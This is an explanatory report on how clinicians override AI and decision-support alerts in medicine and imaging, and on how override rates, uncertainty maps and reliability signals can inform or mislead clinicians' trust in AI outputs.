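Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. If the reviewed overrides were typical, doctors wrongly dismissed about two-thirds of kidney alerts. A display reading "colleagues overrode 78%" would have encouraged them to keep doing so.

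Inappropriate overrides can hurt patients. Five of the 23 studies looked at adverse drug events, and all five reported more of them after inappropriate overrides. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in US primary care, reviewers considered 68% of 496 sampled overrides appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. The sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so the 68% may not apply to other clinicians.

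A doctor can be right to override a correct alert. Poly and colleagues found that "will monitor" was one of the most common reasons for an override. A doctor who gives that reason may accept that two drugs interact and still prescribe both, with extra blood tests. The formula above would count the correct alert as rejected, although the doctor made no mistake.

These findings don't transfer directly to imaging AI. Doctors can judge most medication alerts against their own knowledge of drugs, whereas imaging software usually gives no reasons for its flags, as Knowable Magazine points out. Radiologists may therefore find it harder to tell which flags to override. The studies do show that how often doctors override alerts isn't always a guide to how often they are right to do so, and this is likely to be true of imaging too.

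### Rejected flags for pulmonary embolism

The largest record of overrides in imaging comes from Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues. They collected 117,063 chest CT scans of patients with suspected pulmonary embolism, read by 389 radiologists at eight sites between 2012 and 2024. The sites introduced an AI tool between August 2019 and July 2022. When it detected an embolism, it moved the scan to the top of the worklist and showed an orange alert with the key image.

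AI results were available for 53,880 scans, and the AI flagged 10.7% of them. On average, radiologists agreed with 97% of its negative results and 84% of its flags. The share of flags they rejected fell from 30% to 12% by the second year, then levelled off. Their disagreement with negative results stayed at 2% to 3% throughout.

The fall could mean that radiologists learned which flags to trust, or that they stopped checking them. The formula allows both, as these invented figures per 1,000 flags show:

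| | Wrong flags rejected | Correct flags rejected | Override rate | Wrong flags accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, first year | 90 of 100 | 210 of 900 | 30% | 10 |
| Learning, second year | 90 of 100 | 30 of 900 | 12% | 10 |
| Deference, first year | 180 of 200 | 120 of 800 | 30% | 20 |
| Deference, second year | 60 of 200 | 60 of 800 | 12% | 140 |

Radiologists may have learned to stop rejecting correct flags while catching as many errors as before, or they may have become more deferential and accepted seven times as many wrong flags. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider both explanations, and add that hospitals may have encouraged agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. The vendor also improved the interface during the study, which could have changed how radiologists responded.

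The death rate can't show whether it was safe to accept more flags. The paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged, but its table shows that deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, a difference more than five times its standard error. The AI may have had nothing to do with the rise, since the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and a larger share of emergency scans. Those changes would have made a stable death rate inconclusive too.

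The wide differences between radiologists also changed over time. The median radiologist rejected about 20% of flags at first and eventually none. At the 95th percentile, the rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. Some of this spread must be chance. In the quarter of radiologists with the fewest scans, the median was seven scans, which would produce about one flag. A radiologist who has seen two flags and rejected one has an override rate of 50%, but two flags are very little evidence of how often she generally rejects them.

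Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0% (p = 0.037). Experience, scan volume and time of day made no significant difference. Without knowing which flags were wrong, nobody can say whether the women or the men were closer to the right rate.

The software also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's key image. Radiologists who did this for about 8% of flags rejected 19% of all their flags, as did those who did it for about 45%. Those in between, at about 26%, rejected only 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged radiologists bypassed the AI and the most engaged ones scrutinised it. If so, the same 19% reflects readings made almost independently of the AI in the first group and deliberate rejections of its evidence in the second. A colleague could find both useful but would interpret them differently.

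Repeat scans come closest to showing whether the AI or the radiologist was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days. Among the rescanned patients whose radiologist had rejected an AI flag, the AI and the radiologist agreed on the second scan that 65.4% had no embolism and 30.8% had one. These percentages would match 17 and 8 patients in a group of only 26.

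That is too few for a reliable rate, and the patients were not typical. Doctors order a second scan mainly when a patient stays ill or when they doubt the first result, so most patients whose rejected flag was harmless never have one. A clot can also form or dissolve between scans. Even when the AI and the radiologist both found an embolism on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36.1% of second scans.

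The same problem affects overrides in the other direction. When a radiologist had diagnosed an embolism despite a negative AI result, the radiologist's reading and the AI result were both negative on 54.2% of the second scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the embolism.

### Overrides as preference data

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should treat overrides as training data rather than as failures. A clinician who rejects a recommendation and does something else has shown which action she prefers for that patient. Developers already train language models on comparisons of this kind, usually made by people who rate pairs of answers. A clinician's choice should be more informative, because she is an expert, her decision has real consequences and the outcome may later become known.

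The argument concerns treatment recommendations for long-term illness, but its classification of overrides is useful for any displayed rate. The last column below applies it to the next clinician who sees a similar output:

| Source of the override | Example | What it tells the next clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has stopped taking a medicine, which isn't in the record | Something to check in her own patient |
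| Judgement | An experienced doctor rejects a heart drug because of a high potassium level | The output may be wrong |
| Workflow | There is no time to counsel the patient at this visit | Nothing about whether the output is right |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Nothing about whether the output is right |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug and refers the patient | Nothing reliable, as the output may well be right |

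Singh and colleagues worry most about overrides that reflect the limits of clinicians' capability. In their example, 35 of 50 primary care clinicians override a correct recommendation to start a heart failure drug because they lack the experience to manage it. A system that learned from this 70% override rate would stop recommending the drug, which they call suppression bias. A clinician who saw the 70% rate on her screen could also wrongly conclude that the recommendation was bad.

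Acceptances can be equally misleading. When a clinician accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought, each acceptance is almost no evidence that the recommendation is right. Singh and colleagues therefore propose giving more weight to clinicians with more skill in the relevant area.

Clinicians' skill is hard to measure. The method estimates it from how well the current model predicts a clinician's decisions, so an expert who rightly disagrees with a bad model can at first look unskilled. The paper acknowledges this circularity and proposes checking the model against patients' outcomes. That check requires careful causal analysis because sicker patients may receive different treatment. If the skilled clinicians share a bias, weighting by skill strengthens it. Clinicians also rarely label the type of override they make, so software has to infer it.

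The framework grew out of work on one platform, and Singh and colleagues have not yet published a validation. Their argument that overrides contain information is convincing, but it gives little support for displaying a single percentage, because that percentage combines all five kinds of override.

### The feedback loop

A displayed override rate can change the behaviour it measures. If radiologists see that colleagues rarely reject one kind of flag, they may reject fewer of those flags themselves. The next update then shows a lower rate, which further discourages rejections.

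At Hospital B, 200 of every 1,000 flags are wrong and radiologists reject 12% of all flags. Suppose they had expected their colleagues to reject 20%, and they lower their own rate from 12% by one percentage point for every two points the displayed rate is below 20%. When the display shows 12%, they reject 8%. When it then shows 8%, they reject 6%. The rate next falls to 5% and eventually settles at 4%.

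The AI is wrong as often as before. But radiologists now reject only 40 flags per 1,000, so they accept at least 160 wrong ones, up from 90. A manager who looked only at the override rate might think the AI had improved.

How far the rate falls depends on how strongly clinicians respond. If they responded half as strongly, the rate would settle at about 9%. If they lowered their own rate by one point for every point of shortfall, it would fall to zero. A high displayed rate could have the opposite effect. In the Seoul emergency department, a display of 93% might have led doctors to dismiss even the few relevant alerts they still followed.

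Singh and colleagues describe a related problem in systems that learn from overrides. If a system stops making a recommendation because clinicians kept overriding it, no one can accept or override it again, so the system can't collect evidence that the recommendation was right. Override rates are then low, which makes the system appear to be working. Their example is about recommendations that disappear from the screen, but a flag that everyone accepts causes a similar loss of information.

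An error rate calculated from biopsies or later diagnoses is less affected by a radiologist's deference than the override rate is, because her deference doesn't change whether the patient had the disease. But if the hospital takes her signed report as the correct answer, a wrong flag that she accepts counts as correct, and the measured error rate falls along with the override rate.

No published trial appears to have shown clinicians a historical override rate, so the size of their response is unknown, but two findings give reason to expect one. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, people readily followed a confidence cue that was hardly better than chance. About a third of the radiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the AI, and seeing that only 3% of colleagues had done so could make them more reluctant. A hospital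 that wants to use the rate should test it before assuming it helps.

### Making the record more informative

The most useful addition is a check on who was right. Reviewers need to examine a random sample of accepted outputs as well as overridden ones, because the error rate has two parts:

error rate = (override rate × share of overrides that were right) + (acceptance rate × share of accepted outputs that were wrong)

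At Hospital B, this gives 12% × 92% + 88% × 10.2%, or 20%. Reviewers who looked only at rejected flags would find that 92% of the rejections were right, compared with 58% at Hospital A. They would conclude that Hospital B was doing better and would miss the 90 wrong flags that its radiologists accepted. A sample of 300 accepted flags would be enough to estimate the 10.2% to within about 3.4 percentage points.

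The hospital could then replace "radiologists rejected 12%" with "Of 100 flags like this one, radiologists rejected 12, and 11 of those rejections were right. Of the 88 they accepted, 9 were wrong." The new wording takes longer to read, but it shows the radiologist that colleagues miss some of the errors.

Reviewers should know as little as possible about what the clinician decided. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, reviewers judged 300 overrides of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. They didn't know how often each doctor overrode alerts, and their kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.93, far higher than in Seoul. However, they knew that every case was an override. Including accepted alerts in the sample would hide this.

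Existing records can sometimes replace part of the review. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) uses earlier administrations of the same drug to find allergy alerts that were probably false. In imaging, results from a later biopsy or operation could be used in a similar way, although patients who have one are a selected group, as are those who have repeat scans.

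A second fix is to record the radiologist's reading before she sees the AI output, so that neither a flag nor an override rate can influence whether she agrees with the AI. The usual interface doesn't guarantee this order. In the pulmonary embolism study, the alert nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, but possibly before she had reached a diagnosis.

A first reading without the AI on every scan would take extra time, so a hospital might ask for one on only a random sample, perhaps one scan in 20. This would greatly weaken the feedback loop but might not remove it, because radiologists used to accepting the AI's output may read less carefully even when they can't see it. The resulting disagreement rate also isn't an error rate, since the first reading can be wrong too.

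The hospital can also split the override rate by reason, and could leave out overrides that resulted from a protocol or a lack of time. This depends on clinicians giving a reason, and many don't. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, clinicians overrode 95% of more than 4 million alerts, and 37.7% had no documented reason. If clinicians must give a reason every time, they may choose whichever answer is quickest to click, so it is probably better to have them choose from a short list for only a sample of overrides.

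If the record includes the reasons for past overrides, the radiologist can check whether they apply to the new scan. Nina Kottler, a radiologist quoted by Knowable Magazine, gives the example of an AI tool that is wrong on 30% of scans if the patient moved in the scanner. Suppose radiologists rejected 3 in 10 of that tool's flags, nearly always because of movement. That rate overstates the case for rejecting a new flag if the patient kept still, and may understate it if the image is blurred.

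## Showing where the model performs well and badly

Overall error and override rates can mislead a radiologist about a particular scan, such as one blurred by movement. She needs to know the AI's measured accuracy on similar scans, which is called its region-specific performance.

A region can be part of an image or organ, a group of patients or inputs, or a hospital or scanner. For each of these, a display can show how well the model has done in the past or how uncertain the model is now, as in these invented examples:

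| Region | Signal from past performance | Signal from the model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Part of an image or organ | "Clinicians corrected the top of the prostate outline in 30 of 100 patients" | Red shading over the top of the prostate |
| Group of patients or inputs | "Wrong on 30 of 100 scans blurred by movement" | "Confidence is lower than usual on blurred scans" |
| Hospital or scanner | "14% of negative results from this scanner missed cancer" | "Confidence is lower than usual on this scanner" |

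### Past performance and model uncertainty

A hospital needs cases with known correct answers to measure a model's past performance. But software can calculate the model's uncertainty about a new scan from that scan alone, so developers can show it for every voxel (three-dimensional pixel).

Most work on uncertainty within an image comes from radiotherapy. Before treatment, a clinician outlines the target and the nearby organs on a scan, and AI software often draws a first version for the clinician to correct. Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI-based auto-segmentation*, trained ten versions of such a model on scans from 434 men with prostate cancer, leaving out a different tenth of the scans each time. For every voxel of a new scan, each version gave a softmax value between 0 and 1 for whether the voxel belonged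 to the organ. The uncertainty was the standard deviation of the ten values, which is 0 if they are all the same and about 0.5 if half are 0 and half are 1.

Low uncertainty means that the versions agree, which doesn't guarantee that they are right. Any two versions shared eight-ninths of their training scans, so they could easily learn the same mistakes. If the oncologists who drew the training outlines had always placed the lower edge of the prostate too high, all ten versions would probably do so too, and the map would show low uncertainty there. The standard deviation would also be zero if all ten versions gave a value of 0.5, which is the most uncertain value possible.

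Past performance covers only the kinds of patient in the record. Rogowski and colleagues excluded men with metal hip implants from both the training and the test scans. The software could still produce an uncertainty map for a man with an implant, but the study doesn't show whether the map would be reliable.

The two kinds of signal can be combined. *Leveraging network uncertainty to identify regions in rectal cancer clinical target volume* (Maruccio, Simões and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's uncertainty to identify the parts of an outline likely to need manual edits. A hospital could test its own uncertainty map by counting how often clinicians had corrected the red and blue parts of past outlines. If they corrected red parts in 20% of patients and blue parts in 1%, the hospital could print those rates beside the colours. If the rates were about equal, the colours would not help clinicians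 find errors. The corrections should come from clinicians who had not seen the map, since it could affect where they make changes.

### Two studies of uncertainty maps

Rogowski and colleagues asked four oncologists, with seven to 18 years of outlining experience, to correct the AI's outlines of the prostate and rectum for 35 new patients. The oncologists first worked without the uncertainty map. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same original outlines again with the map laid over the scan, coloured from blue (low uncertainty) to red (high).

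Three of the oncologists timed their work, and all three were faster with the map. Their median times per patient fell by 0.7 minutes from 4.5 (15%), by 1 minute from 7 (14%) and by 2 minutes from 6 (33%). The fourth estimated 7 minutes both with and without the map.

All four also changed fewer voxels of the prostate outline when they had the map. The largest difference was in the areas marked as reliable, with uncertainty between 0 and 0.1, where they changed 50% fewer. The researchers had expected the map to draw attention to uncertain areas. There was no clear trend for the rectum.

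The oncologists' opinions of the map didn't always match its apparent effect on them. Three of the four found it helpful. The fourth did not, but that oncologist's ratings of the outlines changed the most. As a group, the oncologists were slightly less confident in their final prostate outlines with the map, even though they had made fewer corrections. One drawback they reported was that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to make changes outside the coloured area.

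The AI's outlines were already good in the first round, when their median Dice coefficient against the oncologists' corrected versions was 0.97 to 0.99. The Dice coefficient is the usual measure of overlap between two outlines, and ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. Rogowski and colleagues did not compare the corrected outlines with an independent reference, so the study can't show whether the oncologists were right to make fewer corrections.

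Maruccio, Simões and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation*, found no such benefit. They used scans of ten patients with rectal cancer, each with five outlines drawn independently by clinicians. For each patient, they presented one of the five outlines, picked at random, as the AI's, and made the uncertainty map from the differences among the five. Six clinicians then edited the outlines, believing a model had produced both the outlines and the maps.

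Each clinician edited all ten outlines in each of two sessions, two months apart. In each session, five outlines came with a map and five without. This design separates the effect of the map from that of practice. The study's conference abstract, in *ESTRO 2026* (2026), gives median editing times of 4.2 minutes with the map and 4.1 minutes without it. The amount of editing was also similar. From the first session to the second, however, the median time fell from 6.2 to 3.4 minutes and the median amount of editing from 3.0 to 1.1 cm³.

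In questionnaires and interviews, the clinicians said they had little trust in the maps and used them mainly to confirm decisions. Workload, mood and memory of earlier cases seemed to affect their editing more than the maps did. The clinicians thought the maps could be useful for poor outlines if they came to trust them.

| | Rogowski and colleagues | Maruccio and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
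| Clinicians and patients | 4 and 35 | 6 and 10 |
| Source of the map | Disagreement among ten versions of a model | Disagreement among five human outlines |
| Order | Always without the map first | Half with and half without in each session |
| Editing time with the map | 14% to 33% lower for three oncologists | 4.2 minutes, against 4.1 without |
| Fall in editing time from first to second session | Can't be separated from the map's effect | 45% |

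Practice is the simplest explanation for the different results. The oncologists in the first study always had the map on their second attempt. In the second study, the second attempt was 45% faster across outlines with and without a map, a bigger improvement than any oncologist in the first study achieved. Rogowski and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of repetition. But if practice were the only cause, the oncologists would probably also have made fewer corrections to the rectum outline, and they did not consistently do so.

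Trust could also explain some of the difference. The model in the first study had learned from outlines by oncologists at the same hospital, so its outlines probably followed the participants' own conventions. Rogowski and colleagues warn that if a model's training data don't match local practice, an uncertainty map may make clinicians overconfident in areas that the model has outlined wrongly. The maps may also have contained different information, because five clinicians may disagree about an edge that a model would always draw in the same place.

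The second study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. It had about 60 edits with the map and 60 without, and the abstract reports a spread of 3.3 minutes around each median. If that spread is a standard deviation and the edits are treated as independent, the margin of error for the difference is more than a minute. A saving of one minute per patient, which one oncologist achieved in the first study, could have gone undetected. A larger trial that combines the first study's real model with the second's balanced order seems feasible, since three researchers worked on both studies.

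### Ten ways to display uncertainty

A map in continuous colours may not be the best format. Huet-Dastarac, van Acht and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and visualising uncertainty in deep learning-based segmentation for radiation therapy*, showed ten displays to 16 radiation oncologists and therapists at four hospitals in Belgium and the Netherlands. (A table of participants in the paper lists 19.) The clinicians gave each display an overall score from 0 to 5:

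| Display | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outline coloured green where the model is confident and red where it is not | 3.87 |
| One green or red light for the whole organ | 3.23 |
| Outline coloured on a continuous scale | 3.20 |
| Continuous colour map that includes the surrounding area | 3.11 |
| Green or red light for each slice, with lines showing the radiation dose | 1.79 |
| One percentage for each slice | 1.77 |
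| One percentage for the whole organ | 1.73 |

The other three displays scored in between. Many of the clinicians said they had a "binary mind" and that percentages left too much room for interpretation. If they had to use percentages, they wanted an agreed threshold above which they could trust the model. They also expected continuous displays to require more training.

In several hospitals, the discussion led to a combination of two displays. The software would first show one light for the whole organ. If the light was red, the clinician would open the outline with its green and red sections. If it was green, she would not have to check every slice, which could save time. The hospital should first measure how often organs with a green light contain an error that matters, because she could miss those errors.

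Some clinicians suggested that the light could stay green when the model was uncertain about an edge but correcting that edge would not change the radiation dose. This would tie the display more closely to the treatment decision, as a threshold based on the harm of each mistake would. It would also change the meaning of green from "probably right" to "not worth correcting", and users would need to know that.

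These scores are stated preferences, and some participants discussed the displays with each other before scoring them. The study did not measure whether any display made editing faster or more accurate.

### Finding groups of inputs and teaching them

The clinicians in those interviews already knew that the AI did badly for some groups of patients, such as those with a stent or a prosthesis. Other such groups may be less obvious. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that searches for them, describes them in words and teaches them to users in advance. The method looks for groups where people should change how they use the AI, which are not always the groups where its error rate is highest.

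The method has six steps:

1. Collect people's answers to the same kind of task with and without the AI, and record when they used the AI's answer. The AI must not have been trained on these examples.
2. For each example, work out whether the person's own answer or the AI's was better.
3. Turn each example into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images or texts are close together.
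4. Search for a region, defined by a central point and a radius, in which one rule ("use the AI" or "ignore the AI") would prevent the most errors. Add it to the list and search for the next one.
5. Ask a language model to describe the region, using examples from inside and outside it.
6. Teach the regions to new users before they start work.

The fourth step compares the rule with what people already do:

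gain = Σ (loss with current habits − loss with the rule)

The sum covers all the examples in the region. If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, the gain is the number of errors prevented. Suppose an AI is wrong on 30 of 100 blurred scans and radiologists always follow it. If they would get only 12 wrong on their own, the rule "ignore the AI on blurred scans" has a gain of 18. If they already ignored the AI on these scans, teaching them the rule would have a gain of zero.

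The search also limits the size of each region and requires a minimum share of its examples to favour the same rule. In one set of computer tests, each region had to cover between 1% and 20% of the examples, and the minimum share was 80%. An earlier paper, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, explains that a region should be large enough for a lesson to apply to new cases but small enough for a person to understand what the cases have in common.

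The software improves a description by finding an example outside the region that fits the description well and one inside that fits it badly, then prompts the language model to revise it. For one set of road images, the first description was "highways at night in various weather". The software then found an image of a busy city street at night outside the region, and after further revisions the description specified an uncongested highway.

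In training, users first see a summary of the AI's overall performance. Then, for each region, they try an example, find out whether they and the AI were right, and read the description, the rule, and the accuracy of people and the AI in that region. They repeat the lessons they got wrong. The descriptions address a problem in the 2021 study, where users had to work out the regions from examples and only about half succeeded.

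Mozannar and colleagues tested the 2023 method on members of the public, with about 50 in each group. The first task was to spot traffic lights in blurred road images:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| Person alone | 78.5% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% |
| Person with AI, after lessons, with the rule also shown during the task | 79.9% |
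| Person with AI, no lessons, with the rule shown during the task | 81.4% |

Only people who had the lessons without the on-screen rule did significantly better than people who used the AI with no lessons (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). In a second task, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. Their accuracy was about the same with the lessons (74.4%) as without them (75.0%). People who saw the rules without the lessons had a lower accuracy of 69.8%, but the difference was not significant after correction.

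The AI models in these tests are long out of date, and the regions found for them don't apply to newer ones. A hospital could reuse the procedure but would have to repeat the search after a software update. The test on road images is also weak evidence about clinicians, who know their subject well and may already have noticed the AI's worst failures. In the prostate MRI study by Chen and colleagues, feedback on overall performance made no significant difference to eight radiologists. Lessons about regions would be more specific, because radiologists would learn which of the AI's answers to doubt.

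### Marking uncertainty in generated text

In a language model's answer, a region could be a single word, a step in the reasoning or the whole answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared showing uncertainty at each of these three levels with showing none. They analysed the responses of 192 people without medical jobs, 48 for each display, who each answered eight difficult medical questions. The AI's answers were the same in all four groups, and half of them were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

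| Where uncertainty was marked | Agreed with the AI | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Marking each word made people agree with the AI significantly more often. They accepted wrong answers 57.3% of the time, compared with 51.7% without any marking, though the paper's text and table give different figures for this. The increase in agreement did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups.

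Marking each reasoning step, by contrast, made people check less and feel less confident in their own answers. They opened a link on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, down from 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people felt able to judge the answer from the marked steps without outside sources. That would be reasonable if the marks were reliable, but the researchers deliberately did not select answers whose uncertainty was accurate.

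The study varied the source of the confidence figures and the way they were displayed, as well as the level of detail. Figures for words came from token probabilities and were shown by colouring the words. Figures for steps and whole answers were numbers that the model wrote, shown in a diagram of linked arguments and a single bar respectively. The results therefore apply to these three designs and can't isolate the effect of finer detail. A token probability also measures the model's confidence in its choice of word, which can be low because two synonyms would both fit, even if the statement is certainly true.

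A hospital that uses AI to draft clinical notes may do better to mark text according to measured error rates. Reviewers could count the errors in each type of statement in a sample of past notes. If they found mistakes in 2 of 400 diagnoses and 24 of 400 drug doses, the software could mark every dose for checking. The marks would not show which doses were wrong, but they would direct clinicians to statements where errors were 12 times as common as in diagnoses.

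### The cost of narrow regions

The more closely a region matches the patient, the fewer past cases it contains. Suppose that an AI gave negative results for 40 past patients of the same age group, on the same scanner, and that 3 of them had cancer. The error rate is 7.5%, below a biopsy threshold of 10%. But the 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions that works well in small samples, runs from 2.6% to 19.9%. The formula is:

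[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.075), n is the number of cases (40) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the same observed rate, more cases give a narrower interval:

| Errors | Cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 2.6% to 19.9% |
| 15 | 200 | 4.6% to 12.0% |
| 30 | 400 | 5.3% to 10.5% |
| 60 | 800 | 5.9% to 9.5% |

Only the last interval is entirely below the threshold. If a hospital divides 800 cases into 20 equal groups, it gets 20 rates like the one in the first row, and chance alone would make them differ. Even if the true rate were 7.5% in every group, the hospital should expect about one group with no errors and one or two with rates of 15% or more. Displaying all 20 rates would reassure some clinicians and alarm others for no reason.

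A sensible way to choose the size of a region is to start with all the cases and split them only where there is a medical or technical reason to expect a difference, such as a different scanner. The split is worth displaying if it could change a decision, for instance when the two groups' intervals are on opposite sides of the threshold. If a computer search suggested the split, the hospital should check it on cases the search did not use, because a search through many groups will find some that look bad by chance. The 1% minimum in the tests by Mozannar and colleagues would be far too small here, since 1% of 800 cases is eight patients.

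### Pooling sparse data

If a group is medically important but small, the hospital can combine its rate with the overall rate:

pooled rate = (errors in the group + m × overall rate) / (cases in the group + m)

The number m is the weight given to the overall rate, measured in cases. It should be large if the groups' true rates are similar and small if they differ widely. Under a common statistical model, m is about μ(1 − μ)/τ² − 1, where μ is the overall rate and τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true rates. For an overall rate of 7.5% and a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, m is 110.

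Suppose one of the 20 groups has 8 errors in 40 cases, a rate of 20%. Its Wilson interval runs from 10.5% to 34.8%, so the group appears to be above the biopsy threshold. But even if all 20 groups had the same underlying error rate, there is about a one in six chance that at least one would show a rate this high. The pooled rate, which also draws on the other groups' results, is (8 + 8.25) / 150, or 10.8%. This is too close to the threshold to tell whether the group's true rate is above it. If the group had 80 errors in 400 cases, the pooled rate would be 17.3%, because the other groups' results have less weight when a group is larger.

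A small hospital that has just installed the software could use the same formula, starting with the average rate from similar hospitals and giving its own cases more weight as they accumulate. The other hospitals should have the same software version and a similar prevalence of the disease.

Pooling can hide a real problem if the group is unlike the rest. The developers had left men with hip implants out of the training data, so the average error rate for other men is a poor starting point for estimating theirs. The hospital should instead show the group's own count, even if it is only "2 errors in 9 cases", or say there are too few cases to give a rate.

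### Patients in several regions

A patient usually belongs to more than one region. Suppose 8% of the AI's negative results overall are missed cancers, compared with 14% of those from an old scanner and 16% of those for men with hip implants. A man with an implant has a scan on the old scanner, and the AI reports no disease.

When a patient falls into two overlapping regions, the most direct estimate of the model's error rate is the rate among past patients with both features, but there may be very few of them. Mozannar and colleagues resolve overlaps by majority vote among the regions, which gives a rule for using the AI but not a probability. The vote also gives a region with 40 cases the same weight as one with 4,000.

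A hospital could estimate the combined risk by multiplying odds. The odds of a missed cancer are 1.87 times the average on the old scanner and 2.19 times the average for men with implants. If the two effects are independent, this man's odds are 0.087 × 1.87 × 2.19, or 0.356, a risk of 26%. But if most of the men with implants had their scans on the old scanner, the two figures partly measure the same problem and 26% is too high. A regression model fitted to all the cases can allow for this overlap, but checking its result still requires some patients with each combination of features.

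Showing the clinician all three rates would leave her to combine them, and radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment were poor at combining overlapping evidence. Showing one rate and stating which patients it comes from would be better. If the hospital can't estimate the combined risk, it could show the rate for the smallest relevant group with enough cases, checking groups in an order set in advance. For this man, the message might be "Among men with hip implants, 16% of negative results missed cancer (64 of 400). Few of these scans came from this scanner."

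## How a signal can teach over-trust in the cases the model gets wrong

When a display shows where an AI performs well, clinicians have good reason to check its outputs less carefully there. If the signal is usually right, they trust it more and check even less. But some of the outputs it marks as reliable are wrong, and clinicians may catch fewer of these errors than they would without the signal, even if their decisions improve on average.

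### Where the missed errors are

Suppose an AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans. Without a signal, clinicians catch 60% of its errors and miss 40. The hospital then adds a signal that marks 850 outputs as reliable and 150 as doubtful. Clinicians look hard at the doubtful outputs and catch 90% of the errors there, but they catch only 20% of the errors among the reliable ones:

| Outputs | Errors | Missed without the signal | Missed with the signal |
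|---|---|---|---|
| 850 marked reliable | 30 | 12 | 24 |
| 150 marked doubtful | 70 | 28 | 7 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 31 |

Clinicians miss nine fewer errors in total, but they miss twice as many among the reliable outputs, which now account for 24 of the 31 misses. A hospital that counted only the total would call this a success and overlook that increase.

The result depends on how well the signal sorts the errors. If each group contained 50 errors, clinicians would miss 40 in the reliable group and 5 in the doubtful group, for a total of 45, which is more than they would miss with no signal. This second signal is still informative, since a third of the doubtful outputs are wrong, compared with 5.9% of the reliable ones. Its AUC is 0.69, so it would pass a test of whether it separates right from wrong outputs better than chance. Labelling the reliable group "94% of these outputs are right"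 would also be calibrated.

Experience can make the "reliable" label look better than it is. In the first example, one in 28 outputs labelled reliable is wrong. Clinicians who catch 60% of these errors find one error in about every 47 such outputs. Once their catch rate falls to 20%, they find one in about every 142. As clinicians check less, they find fewer errors and the label seems more trustworthy, unless someone tells them about the errors they missed.

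### When a signal increases total misses

Write s for the share of the AI's errors that the signal marks as reliable and c for the share of errors that clinicians catch without it. With the signal, they catch a share c_R of the errors marked reliable and c_D of those marked doubtful. Total misses rise if:

s × (c − c_R) > (1 − s) × (c_D − c)

The left side is the extra misses among reliable outputs, and the right side is the extra catches among doubtful ones. If c_D is higher than c_R, the condition becomes:

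s > (c_D − c) / (c_D − c_R)

With the catch rates in the example, the limit is 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%. The first signal marks 30% of the errors as reliable and reduces misses, while the second marks 50% and increases them.

The formula includes the clinicians' accuracy but not the AI's. A signal that leads clinicians to relax can do more harm when they are good at catching errors on their own. If they caught 80% of errors unaided, the limit would be only 14%, and even the first signal would raise misses from 20 to 31.

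This comparison treats every miss as equally harmful. If missing an error marked reliable does w times as much harm as missing one marked doubtful, the left side of the first inequality should be multiplied by w. The first signal adds 12 misses among errors marked reliable and removes 21 among those marked doubtful, so it does more harm than good if w is above 1.75. W could be that high if the errors marked reliable were mostly missed cancers and those marked doubtful were mostly false alarms.

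A designer could reply that the whole purpose of a signal is to reduce checking of reliable outputs. With the first signal, this is a good argument if clinicians spend the time they save on the doubtful outputs. They would then miss 37 errors, still fewer than 40, even if they stopped checking reliable outputs altogether. If the hospital gives them more scans to read instead, and they still catch only 60% of the errors among doubtful outputs, they will miss 52.

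Someone also has to decide whether the remaining errors are acceptable. Going back to the old level of checking would catch 12 more errors among the 850 reliable outputs. If the extra checking took a minute per output, each of those errors would take about 71 minutes to find. That is probably worthwhile for a missed cancer, but not for a slightly misplaced outline that wouldn't change the treatment.

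### Tests of a reliability signal

Testing this mechanism directly requires showing clinicians a reliability signal and reporting results separately for model errors that the signal marks as reliable. The available studies of this kind are small.

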